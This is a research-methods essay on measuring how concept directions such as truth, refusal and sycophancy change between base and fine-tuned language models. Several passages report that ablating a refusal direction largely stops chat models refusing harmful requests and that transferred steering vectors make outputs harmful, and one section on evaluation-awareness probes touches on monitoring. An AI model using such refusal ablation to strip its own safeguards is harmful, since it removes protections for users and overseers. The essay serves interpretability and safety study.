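To compare directions between unrelated models, researchers first fit a map from one model's activations to the other's. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) ran the same texts through two models and stored the activations as the rows of two matrices, $X_A$ and $X_B$. It then used least squares to find the matrix $M$ that minimises $\|X_B - X_A M\|$. Multiplying a direction from the first model by $M$ expresses it in the second model's coordinates. Without steering, none of Llama 2 7B's outputs were harmful. Steering with a harmfulness vector mapped from Qwen2 7B made 96% of them harmful, the same share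 as steering with Llama's own vector.

But a map like this is a poor way to measure change. When there are fewer texts than dimensions, least squares can usually fit the activations exactly. The map then sends the first model's difference of means on those texts to the second model's, regardless of what either model represents. Huang and colleagues' more convincing result is that maps fitted on texts for one concept also worked for vectors of other concepts. Between a base model and its successor, a fitted map would also absorb the rotation the researcher wants to measure, so it is better to compare the coordinates directly.

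### Four kinds of change

| Change | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Angle: the concept shifts activations in a new direction | Cosine similarity between the directions estimated in each model |
| Separation: texts with and without the concept move closer together or further apart along a direction | $d'$ or AUROC on held-out texts |
| Average position: activations on all texts shift along a direction | Difference in mean projection on the same texts |
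| Effect on output: later layers respond more or less strongly | Change in behaviour under steering or ablation |

To measure separation, project held-out activations onto the direction. Let $m^+$ and $m^-$ be the mean projections of texts with and without the concept, and $s$ the standard deviation within each class. Then

$$d' = \frac{m^+ - m^-}{s}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

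where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second formula holds if the projections in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread.

Suppose flattering replies have a mean projection of 6 and candid ones a mean of 2, with a standard deviation of 2. Then $d'$ is 2 and the AUROC is 0.92. A monitor that flags everything above 4 wrongly flags 16% of candid replies. Now suppose tuning adds 3 to every projection. The angle, $d'$ and the AUROC do not change, but the monitor now flags 69% of candid replies. A researcher who looked only at AUROC would miss this, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

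The order in which a direction ranks two classes can also reverse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.3 on a new benchmark for a direction meant to distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. The result came from the middle layers of a Nemotron model, with activations averaged over tokens. An AUROC of 0.3 is as far from chance as 0.7, so the direction separated the two classes, but in the reverse order.

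A direction can turn noticeably with only a small loss of separation. Suppose the two classes are round clouds with the same spread in every direction. If the line between their centres turns by an angle $\theta$, the distance between the centres along the old direction is multiplied by $\cos\theta$. The spread stays the same, so $d'$ is also multiplied by $\cos\theta$. A 30-degree turn therefore preserves 87% of the separation, which in the example above lowers the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.89.

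Real clouds aren't round, so the cosine rule may not hold exactly for them. Tsatsos measured rotations of 17 to 35 degrees between base models and their successors, but the old probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the four successors fine-tuned on a reasoning model's outputs, the old probes achieved 88–98% of the separation of newly trained ones, compared with the 82–86% predicted by the cosine rule. Part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to the probe's weights, so it didn't affect the scores. He calls this pattern exploratory, and it did not hold consistently in the instruction-tuned successors.

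A more extreme example comes from Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They looked for a direction in a reward model's activations that predicts which of two responses people prefer, and fitted it separately on two halves of 941 users. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92. The cosine gives all coordinates equal weight, whereas the correlation between two sets of scores depends on how much the activations actually vary:

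$$\operatorname{corr}(h^\top u,\, h^\top w) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, w}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u \;\cdot\; w^\top \Sigma\, w}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the vectors being scored. Two directions can have a low cosine similarity but produce highly correlated scores if they differ mainly where activations barely vary, so this correlation is worth reporting alongside the cosine.

Steering can test whether the later layers still respond to the direction as they did before, which none of these measurements shows. One can steer each model with its own vector and then with the other model's, and record how fast the behaviour changes as the steering strength increases. If the old vector has lost its effect in the tuned model but a newly estimated one works, the direction that affects the behaviour has moved. If neither works, the later layers probably respond less to the concept, although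 a tuned model that never flatters may also have little flattery left for steering to reduce. Steering towards both more and less flattery helps to distinguish these two explanations.

### The noise ceiling

An estimated direction is the true difference of means $v$ plus an error $e$ that depends on which texts the researcher happened to use. With $n_1$ examples of the concept and $n_2$ without it, all independent, the expected squared length of the error is

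$$T = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

where $\Sigma$ is now the covariance within each class and its trace $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. Each coordinate adds a little error, and with thousands of coordinates the total can easily be as large as the signal.

Take two independent estimates of the same vector, $v + e$ and $v + e'$. Their inner product is

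$$(v+e)^\top(v+e') = \|v\|^2 + v^\top e' + e^\top v + e^\top e'$$

The last three terms average to zero. The squared length of each estimate averages $\|v\|^2 + T$, because here the error is multiplied by itself and doesn't cancel. Dividing gives

$$\cos \approx \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + T}$$

This is the noise ceiling: the cosine one should expect even if the direction has not changed at all.

For example, if there are 4,096 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, and the true difference has length 8, then $\|v\|^2 = 64$ and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) = 4{,}096$. With 128 examples on each side, $T = 4{,}096 \times 2/128 = 64$, so half of each estimate's squared length is noise and the ceiling is 0.50. The last column of the table below gives an estimated direction's AUROC on new texts. The direction's expected $d'$ on those texts is $\|v\|^2/\sqrt{\|v\|^2 + T}$.

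| Examples a side | $T$ | Noise ceiling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,024 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 256 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 128 | 64 | 0.50 | >0.999 |
| 1,024 | 8 | 0.89 | >0.999 |

A direction estimated from 32 examples per side classifies almost perfectly, yet two such estimates have a cosine of only 0.20. High accuracy therefore does not show that an estimate is precise enough for comparing angles. Random errors spread over thousands of dimensions hardly affect a projection, but together they lower the cosine.

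Real models behave similarly. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) estimated directions for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts in models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using short stories written by language models. With 8 stories per side, the median AUROC was already 0.81–0.93, depending on the model, but independent estimates had a cosine of only 0.39–0.47. With 128 stories per side, the cosine was 0.91–0.93. The formula predicts the same range. A cosine of 0.39 implies that $T$ is 1.56 times $\|v\|^2$. Using 16 times as many stories reduces this ratio to 0.098, which raises the ceiling to 0.91. Starting from 0.47 gives 0.93.

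With 500 stories a side, the formula predicts about 0.98, but Scherbakov and colleagues measured 0.994–0.995. For this test, they put the honest and dishonest versions of each plot in the same half, so whatever the two versions share cancels in the subtraction. For paired texts, $T$ is the trace of the covariance of the differences, divided by the number of pairs. Pairing seems to have reduced the error energy to roughly a quarter, as much as using four times as many stories would.

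### Correcting for noise

Suppose that the true directions in models $A$ and $B$ have a cosine of $c$, and that the errors in the two estimates are independent. The same calculation gives

$$c_{\text{observed}} \approx c\,\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the noise ceilings of the two models. Dividing the observed cosine by $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$ therefore recovers $c$. In the example with 128 examples a side, an observed cosine of 0.40 would correspond to a true one of 0.80.

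One can measure the ceiling without knowing $v$ or $\Sigma$. Split the texts into two random halves, estimate the direction from each, and take the cosine $h$ between the two estimates. Each half contains only half the data, so $h$ is lower than the ceiling for the full set, which is

$$r = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

With halves of 64, $h$ is about 0.33 and the formula returns 0.50, as it should.

Reliability varies a lot between concepts, so a single ceiling won't work for all of them. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) found split-half cosines of at least 0.91 for most of its steering vectors, but only 0.45 to 0.84 for the image-derived emotion and spatial vectors in two models. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses the split-half cosines of two error directions, rather than 1,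 as the reference point for judging how similar the directions are.

Bootstrapping, which resamples the same texts with replacement, overestimates the ceiling because every resample inherits the peculiarities of the original set. In the example with 128 texts a side, two bootstrap estimates would have a cosine of about 0.67, although the ceiling is 0.50. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared refusal directions across training methods using 256 pairs of prompts. Its bootstrap cosines were above 0.9 almost everywhere, which is reassuring, but they were only 0.7 to 0.8 in some early and middle layers of the tuned Qwen3 8B models. The true ceiling in those layers is probably even lower, so a low cosine between training methods there is weak evidence of change.

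The correction assumes independent errors, but researchers normally run the *same* prompts through both models. If the flattering replies in the sample happen to mention restaurants more often than the candid ones, both estimates will contain a bit of "restaurant". Let $\rho$ be the share of the error energy that the two models have in common. With equal signal lengths and equal $T$ in both models, the observed cosine becomes

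$$c_{\text{observed}} \approx \frac{c\,\|v\|^2 + \rho\, T}{\|v\|^2 + T}$$

With 128 examples per side and $\rho = 0.9$, the observed cosine would be 0.45 for two directions that are truly perpendicular and 0.95 for two that are identical. The second value is far above the supposed ceiling of 0.50, and the split-half correction would turn it into 1.9, which is impossible for a cosine.

Using different prompts for each model would remove the shared errors, but it could add a real difference in content. A better solution is to split one set of prompts at random into halves 1 and 2, estimate all four directions, and compare across both models and halves:

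$$\hat{c} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(\hat v_{A1}, \hat v_{B2}) + \cos(\hat v_{A2}, \hat v_{B1})\right]}{\sqrt{\cos(\hat v_{A1}, \hat v_{A2})\,\cos(\hat v_{B1}, \hat v_{B2})}}$$

Each cosine compares estimates from different texts, and each estimate uses half the data, so the ceiling needs no further adjustment. If the true cosine is 0.8 and the split-half cosines are 0.33, the numerator is about 0.27 and the ratio recovers 0.8. The ratio is unstable when the denominator is small, and it can exceed 1 by chance. Near-duplicate prompts have to go into the same half, or the errors will be correlated again.

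### The chance level

The other end of the scale is the cosine expected between unrelated vectors. The cosine between a fixed unit vector and a random one, with all directions equally likely, is the random vector's component along the fixed one. The squares of the random vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$, and so does the square of this component. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses this baseline to argue that even a cosine of 0.05 is unlikely to arise by chance.

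Cosines between vectors computed from activations vary much more than the formula for random vectors predicts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the cosines between vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, which has 5,376 dimensions. Their mean was 0.03, but their standard deviation was 0.28, about 20 times what the formula gives. Cosines between random vectors would vary this much in a space of only 13 dimensions. Part of the spread is due to some of the concepts being related.

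Another likely reason is that a few coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the rest. Suppose four of 4,096 coordinates have a standard deviation of 50 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. Those four then dominate both the inner product and the lengths, and the cosine between unrelated vectors has a standard deviation of about a third. If both models also process the same prompts, the errors in the large coordinates will tend to have the same sign in both models, which raises the cosine. Tsatsos found that raw cosines between one base model and its successors ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts he left out and which layer he selected.

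To correct for this, he divided every coordinate in both models by its standard deviation in the base model. Scaling each model by its own standard deviations instead changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the layers he used. Rescaling changes what the angle means, so a paper should specify which version it reports.

Finding that a concept's directions in a base model and its successor are more similar than chance shows little, since nearly everything in the two models is similar. A more useful test is whether the concept's direction has rotated more than other directions have. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from the same prompts, using labels unrelated to safety, such as whether the prompt begins with "How". In the successors fine-tuned on a reasoning model's outputs, the safety direction rotated about as much as the controls, and the direction for prompt length rotated more. Without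 the controls, a rotation of 30 to 35 degrees could easily be mistaken for evidence that this training had specifically altered the representation of harm.

Random directions are still useful for checking a separation score if one looks at the spread of their AUROCs. The average is uninformative because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.6 into 0.4, so random directions average 0.5 by symmetry.

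### Templates, layers and norms

A chat template adds markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, so if the researcher uses it only for the tuned model, the two models process different tokens. Scherbakov and colleagues placed the same stories in three chat formats and estimated the directions from the story tokens alone. The median agreement between formats, on their cosine-based measure, was 0.94 to 0.97, so changing the template alone lowers agreement by a few hundredths. The effect was largest for concepts about how a reply is written, such as verbosity, and smallest for emotional and moral ones, such as comforting versus tormenting. The shifts were similar across many concepts, which is another reason to include control directions.

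Feeding both models plain text, as Tsatsos did, guarantees identical tokens, but it takes the chat model out of its normal format. Using the same template in both models isn't ideal either. If the result holds with both methods, the format is unlikely to explain it.

The choice of layer should not depend on the result, because a researcher who computes cosines at 32 layers and reports the lowest will find apparent change even where there is only noise. A concept's direction also changes from layer to layer, so *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) recommends computing each cosine within a layer and then averaging the cosines. Averaging the vectors over layers first would mix nearly perpendicular vectors and destroy the relationship being measured. A low cosine between different layers could be due to depth alone, but a high one can still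 be informative. In Gemma 3 12B, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* found cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 between vectors for three kinds of hint, taken from layers as far apart as 12 and 41.

The overall length of the activations can change as well. If tuning makes every activation 20% longer, every projection grows by 20% although nothing about flattery has changed. Cosines and $d'$ are unaffected, but raw projections and steering strengths are no longer comparable. To make strengths comparable across layers and models, Scherbakov and colleagues steer with

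$$\delta = \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat v$ has length one and $\bar n$ is the average activation length at that layer. An $\alpha$ of 0.25 then adds a vector a quarter as long as a typical activation. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar adjustment before comparing the lengths of refusal directions across models.

### Who wrote the texts

A larger problem arises when each model writes its own contrasting replies, because the author of the texts can affect the direction substantially.

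Eldagla and colleagues gave identical instructions to two language models, had each write contrasting pairs of responses for six concepts, and estimated all the directions in the same reward model. Any disagreement between directions for the same concept therefore came from differences between the two models' writing and from sampling error.

| Concept | Split-half cosine, one author | Split-half cosine, other author | Cosine between authors |
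|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Repetition | 0.85 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| Mean of all six | about 0.95 | about 0.95 | 0.667 |

Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the two halves of each author's texts gave nearly the same direction. For repetition, the cosine was negative (the two directions were about 104 degrees apart), although both sets of texts looked correct on inspection. Repetition lowers the average considerably, and the other five concepts average 0.85, close to the 0.87 that Scherbakov and colleagues found between their two story-writing models. Six concepts in a single reward model are a small sample, so the negative cosine may be unusual, but moderate disagreement appears in both studies.

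The noise ceiling doesn't detect differences in writing style between two models, because the same model wrote both halves of each dataset. Suppose an SFT model and a DPO model each write their own replies, and their sycophancy directions have a cosine of 0.8 with split-half values of 0.95. Training may have rotated the direction, but a difference in writing style could produce the same numbers even if the two models represented sycophancy identically.

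Measuring classification accuracy doesn't detect the problem either. In the story experiments, a direction estimated from one author's stories classified the other author's stories with a median AUROC of at least 0.993. An author's habits can add a large component to the direction without interfering with classification.

Eldagla and colleagues recommend either using texts by a single, named author or averaging the direction over several authors. Comparisons across training must use the same texts for both models, preferably by several authors. Replies written by the models themselves are still worth studying because a monitor would encounter them in use. Running both models on both sets of replies separates the effect of training from the effect of the text. The difference between models on the same replies reflects training, and the difference between sets of replies in the same model reflects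 the text.

### A comparison protocol

1. **Establish the lineage.** Confirm that the later model's weights descend from the earlier model's and that both use the same tokeniser. If they don't, use a fitted map, and fit it on texts unrelated to the concept.
2. **Fix the texts.** Use matched pairs from at least two authors, and feed identical tokens to both models. Repeat the comparison with a chat template in both.
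3. **Fix the analysis.** Choose the estimator, token position, layer and coordinate scaling before looking at any difference between the models, or report every layer.
4. **Run a pilot to set the sample size.** If halves of $m$ texts a side give a split-half cosine of $h$, a ceiling of $r$ requires about $m\,\frac{1-h}{h}\cdot\frac{r}{1-r}$ texts a side. In the 4,096-dimensional example, halves of 64 give 0.33, and reaching a ceiling of 0.95 takes about 2,400.
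5. **Measure the angle.** Split the texts by topic, compare the models across opposite halves and divide by the within-model cosines. Report the uncorrected values too.
6. **Add controls.** Repeat step 5 for unrelated labels on the same texts and for at least one unrelated concept. Attribute a rotation to the concept only if it clearly exceeds theirs.
7. **Measure separation.** Apply the earlier model's direction to the later model's activations on held-out texts, and compare its signed $d'$ and AUROC with those of the later model's own direction. Include texts from an author who contributed nothing to the estimates.
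8. **Measure average position.** Project both models' activations on the same texts onto the earlier direction. Report the difference in means in units of the earlier model's within-class standard deviation, next to the shifts along the control directions.
9. **Measure the effect on output.** Steer each model with both directions, towards and away from the behaviour, at several strengths relative to the activation norm. Ablate each direction as well, and check that the text remains fluent.

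## Comparisons of released base and tuned models

Many developers release both a base model and a chat version of it, so researchers can compare the two without any training by running the same texts through both and estimating a direction in each. The clearest result so far is that the direction separating true from false statements changes very little during post-training. Results for refusal directions disagree, in large part because a contrast used to estimate them measures something different in a base model than in a chat model.

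### Llama 2 and its chat version

Measurements from 2023 compared Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 7B Chat on sycophancy, agreeableness, survival instinct and other traits. Each trait's vector was the difference in mean activations at the letter of the chosen answer to two-choice questions. The base and chat vectors had a cosine similarity near 1 in the earliest layers. The similarity then fell, but for some traits it rose again to about 0.9 near layer 11 of 32.

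Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited as Rimsky and colleagues) found a similar curve in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The cosine declined with depth except for a peak between layers 7 and 15, and they concluded that RLHF had changed the representations less in those layers than elsewhere.

The near-perfect agreement in the earliest layers probably has little to do with sycophancy. In those layers, the activation at the answer letter still mostly encodes the letter itself, which the two models are likely to represent almost identically. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the chat model's activations for refusal, examples with and without the behaviour overlapped at layer 9 and separated at layer 10. Other behaviours also separated about a third of the way through the network. The cosine therefore recovers at roughly the depth where the vectors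 begin to track the behaviours. The dip before that depth may partly reflect a low noise ceiling, since a weak contrast leaves an estimate that is mostly sampling error.

To test transfer, they also added the base model's vectors to the chat model's activations and measured how its answers changed. The vectors steered the chat model, most strongly between layers 10 and 15. This is good evidence that the chat model still responds to the base model's directions. It is weak evidence that RLHF changed those layers less than others, because the chat model's own vectors also work best around layer 13.

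Even a model's own sycophancy vector can have little effect on questions of this kind. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it, while adding the corrigibility vector raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Little can be learned from testing whether a trait's vector transfers to another model if it barely steers the model it came from.

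### Truth in Llama 3.1 and Mistral

Du and colleagues made a broader comparison. For truth, they used base, instruct and SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, with the SFT versions tuned on a version of the Tülu data. They used short, unambiguous statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Without a chat template, they estimated each truth direction as the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at the last token, in layer 12 of the Llama models and layer 13 of the Mistral models. The directions were highly similar across the three Llama models.

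They then tested whether the base model's direction still worked in the tuned models. For each of six datasets, they estimated a direction on the other five, used it as a probe, and used it to steer. In the steering test, the model saw four labelled examples and then had to call a new statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". Let $P$ be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" on false statements, and $\tilde{P}$ the same quantity after adding the direction. The score is the share of the largest possible change that steering achieved:

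$$\text{IE} = \frac{\tilde{P} - P}{1 - P}$$

For example, if steering moves the average from −0.8 to 0.8, the score is 1.6/1.8, or 0.89. The score for changes from true to false uses a matching formula. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Statements about | Probe accuracy, own direction (%) | Probe accuracy, base direction (%) | Steering, own direction | Steering, base direction |
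|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.65 | 95.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.18 | 98.94 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.73 | 92.18 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.75 | 96.46 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.18 | 95.13 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.47 | 80.86 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

On average, the base direction did slightly better than the instruct model's own, with 93.2% against 92.7% accuracy and steering scores of 0.78 against 0.76. The gaps were equally small in the Llama SFT model. In Mistral's instruct model, the base probe's accuracy ranged from 0.2 percentage points lower to 4.7 points higher, and no steering score differed by more than 0.02. Du and colleagues excluded the Mistral SFT model from this comparison because its probes performed no better than guessing.

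Steering is a more informative test here than probe accuracy, which is weak evidence on its own because a direction can turn 30 degrees and lose little separation. In the steering tests, the tuned models' later layers still respond to the base direction about as strongly as to a direction newly estimated from the tuned models.

Activations can change along a direction even if the direction itself is stable. On the city statements, the same base probe scored 81.06% on the base model, 85.32% on the SFT model and 95.91% on the instruct model. The probe has no offset, so it separates the classes at a projection of zero. Accuracy may therefore have risen because true and false statements moved further apart, or because both classes shifted so that zero fell more nearly between them. Reporting $d'$ would distinguish these explanations.

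Du and colleagues also found a change when they copied whole activations between models. They took one model's activation for a true statement and inserted it into another model that was processing a false one. Copying from the base model to a tuned model almost always changed the verdict, but copying in the opposite direction often failed. The tuned models could still use the base model's representations of facts, but they had also developed representations that the base model couldn't use. This is compatible with a stable truth direction, because that direction is only one of several thousand dimensions.

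These tests all concern true-or-false judgments of simple factual statements. A model could keep its truth direction throughout training and still become more or less willing to tell a user something unwelcome.

### One direction for refusal in chat models

The standard method for studying refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and every chat template token between the instruction and the reply. From these candidate vectors, they selected the one with the cleanest effect on refusals in separate validation prompts.

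They then tested whether refusal depends on the selected direction. Ablating the direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the share of refusals fell from 95% to 1%. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, the steered Gemma 7B declined because, it said, yoga could be dangerous. Ablation barely changed general benchmark scores, apart from a drop on TruthfulQA. The direction therefore passes the hardest of the tests for a concept direction, since the chat models depend on it even when nothing is added to their activations.

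A refusal direction can exist without preference tuning. Arditi and colleagues classify the Qwen and Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning and the other seven models as aligned by preference optimisation, and they found a refusal direction in both groups.

Arditi and colleagues also asked whether the refusal direction exists before post-training. In four pairs of models, they ran harmful and harmless instructions through both the base and the chat version and measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the chat model's refusal direction. The base models showed nearly the same pattern as the chat models, with high similarity on harmful prompts and low similarity on harmless ones. They infer that safety training repurposes an existing representation instead of creating a new one.

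This inference is plausible, but the check can't establish what the direction represents in a base model. A base model would produce the same pattern if it distinguished dangerous requests from ordinary ones but had no tendency to refuse either kind. Base models commonly make this distinction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), for example, reports that harmfulness could be read from base models with a different architecture, Mamba, at sizes from 130 million to 7 billion parameters.

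### The base model's direction in tuned models

Du and colleagues instead estimated the direction in the base model and tested it in tuned ones. They again used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, from the public datasets AdvBench and Alpaca. This time the base direction had a very low cosine similarity with the directions from both the SFT and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often each model refused 100 harmless and 100 harmful test prompts. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry".

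| Model | Harmless: no change (%) | Harmless: own direction added (%) | Harmless: base direction added (%) | Harmful: no change (%) | Harmful: own direction ablated (%) | Harmful: base direction ablated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 1 | 59 | – | 21 | 17 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT (Tülu 3) | 1 | 100 | 85 | 99 | 79 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 | 100 | 8 | 98 | 1 | 95 |
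| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 2 | 75 | 9 | 98 | 0 | 87 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 3 | 68 | 27 | 85 | 4 | 13 |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base direction transfers poorly. The Llama instruct and Gemma results fit these conclusions well. The Qwen result is mixed, because ablating the base direction had 89% of the effect of ablating the chat model's own direction. In the Llama SFT model, ablation provides little evidence for or against transfer, because the model still refused 79% of harmful prompts after ablation of its own direction.

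Oddly, adding the same vector produces a refusal rate of 85% in the SFT model but 8% in the instruct model. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is inherently more inclined to refuse and that DPO may have weakened this inclination in the instruct model. Without steering, though, the two models refuse at almost identical rates. Meta's instruct model was also not trained from this SFT model, so DPO is only one of many differences between them. In addition, refusal rates at a single steering strength are not enough to tell how differently the models respond. That strength may be just enough to trigger refusals in one model and fall just short in the other, in which case slightly stronger steering would produce refusals in both.

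The Llama directions also come from different places in the prompt. Du and colleagues chose the most effective position in each model, which was the fourth token from the end in the base model, the second from the end in the SFT model and the last in the instruct model. The base model's template ends with only a line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon, so its direction probably comes from the end of the request. The instruct model's direction comes from the point just before the reply. This difference may well matter, because *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) estimates a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction in the tokens after it, and finds that the two have different effects. The truth directions all came from the same position in the same plain text. The refusal comparison is therefore less controlled, which may explain some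 of the difference between the truth and refusal results.

But position can't be the whole explanation. In Gemma and Qwen, the base and tuned directions came from the same layer and position, and the base direction still transferred poorly to Gemma.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A more general problem is that the contrast groups prompts by whether they are harmful, not by whether the model refuses them. In a well-trained chat model, the two groupings are nearly the same. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 98 of the 100 harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, so the difference between the two sets of activations includes both the recognition of harm and the preparation of a refusal. The base model refused only 21 of the harmful prompts, so its difference of means contains the recognition of harm in full but much less of whatever precedes a refusal.

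A small model of the activations shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a harmful prompt shifts the activation by a vector $u$, and that an upcoming refusal shifts it by a further vector $w$. If the model refuses a share $p^+$ of harmful prompts and $p^-$ of harmless ones, the difference of means is

$$d = u + (p^+ - p^-)\,w$$

With the refusal rates above, the estimated direction is $u + 0.20\,w$ for the base model and $u + 0.98\,w$ for the instruct model. Suppose $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular, equally long and identical in both models, so that post-training has changed how often the model refuses but not how it represents harm or refusal. The two estimated directions still differ, with a cosine of 0.84.

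The effects on behaviour would differ much more than one would expect from the cosine. Adding the base direction pushes the activation towards refusal only a fifth as far as adding the instruct direction. When the instruct model is about to refuse a harmful prompt, with activation $u + w$, ablating the instruct direction removes 99% of the refusal component, while ablating the base direction removes only 23%. A base direction could therefore fail both transfer tests, as it did in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, even if neither underlying representation had changed.

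The SFT direction offers some support for this account. When Du and colleagues added it to the instruct model, the model refused 98% of harmless prompts. When they ablated it, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 98% to 36%. The two models' directions were thus fairly interchangeable, even though different organisations tuned the models on different data. The small model predicts this, because both tuned models refuse nearly all harmful prompts and their differences of means should contain the same mixture of $u$ and $w$.

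But the account can't explain the very low cosine that Du and colleagues measured between the base and instruct directions, because if $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular, that cosine can't fall below 0.75, whatever the lengths of the two vectors. Sampling error probably contributed little, at least for the tuned models, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even tiny random subsets of such prompts gave nearly the same direction, and that this direction was specific to the contrast between harmful and benign prompts. The different token positions and templates could explain the rest, and so could a real change in how the model represents refusal. The small model also can't explain the 85% in the SFT model unless that model's later layers turn a strong signal of harm into a refusal and the instruct model's do not, at least from layer 11 onwards.

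The direct way to separate the two components is to hold harmfulness constant and compare harmful prompts that a model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers. This is difficult with released models. At a refusal rate of 21%, collecting 100 refusals from the base model takes about 480 harmful prompts. At a rate of 98%, collecting 100 answers from the instruct model takes about 5,000, and AdvBench contains only 520. The few harmful prompts that the instruct model answers are also likely to be unusual, perhaps because they are only mildly harmful. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and that some models refuse, could help make up for the shortage of suitable prompts.

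The truth comparison avoids this problem because "Paris is in France" is true whichever model reads it. With refusal, the label on the text stands in for the model's behaviour, and it does this well in only one of the two models. Comparisons of sycophancy can have the same problem. Suppose a researcher compares prompts that invite flattery by including a user's opinion with prompts that don't. The resulting direction will include the preparation of a flattering reply in a model that flatters, but may mostly track the presence of an opinion in a model that has stopped flattering. Researchers should therefore report how often each model shows the behaviour on each set of texts before comparing the two directions.

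### Base models that already refuse

Base models can refuse harmful instructions even without being instructed to be safe. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on 100 harmful instructions. The base models refused 48% on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

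Kissane and colleagues estimated refusal directions from 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions in both the base and chat models, then used each direction to steer the base models. With either direction, the Qwen and Gemma base models refused over 88% of harmful requests. Ablating the refusal direction almost eliminated the refusals these base models produced without steering. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training mainly strengthens a mechanism these two models already had.

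Differences in method may explain why Du and colleagues reached a seemingly contradictory result with the same Qwen and Gemma models. Kissane and colleagues applied chat-model directions to base models, and Du and colleagues applied base-model directions to chat models. A chat direction contains a large refusal component, so it can trigger refusals even in a base model that responds only weakly to that component. A base direction contains less of it and may fail in the chat model. Kissane and colleagues also adjusted the steering strength, whereas Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length. A direction that produces few refusals at that length might produce many at three times the strength. Both sets of results are therefore compatible with a refusal representation that exists before chat training and grows stronger during it, but they don't prove this because neither group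 separated harmfulness from refusal.

LLaMA 1 7B behaved differently. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but often by claiming not to understand or not to know how, which Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals". Adding directions still induced refusals, but ablating them did not remove the base model's own refusals. In Vicuna 7B, the chat version, ablating the chat direction removed refusals, but ablating the base direction did not. If many of the base model's refusals express inability and the chat model's express disapproval, the phrase-matching score treats two different behaviours as one, and there is less reason to expect them to share a direction.

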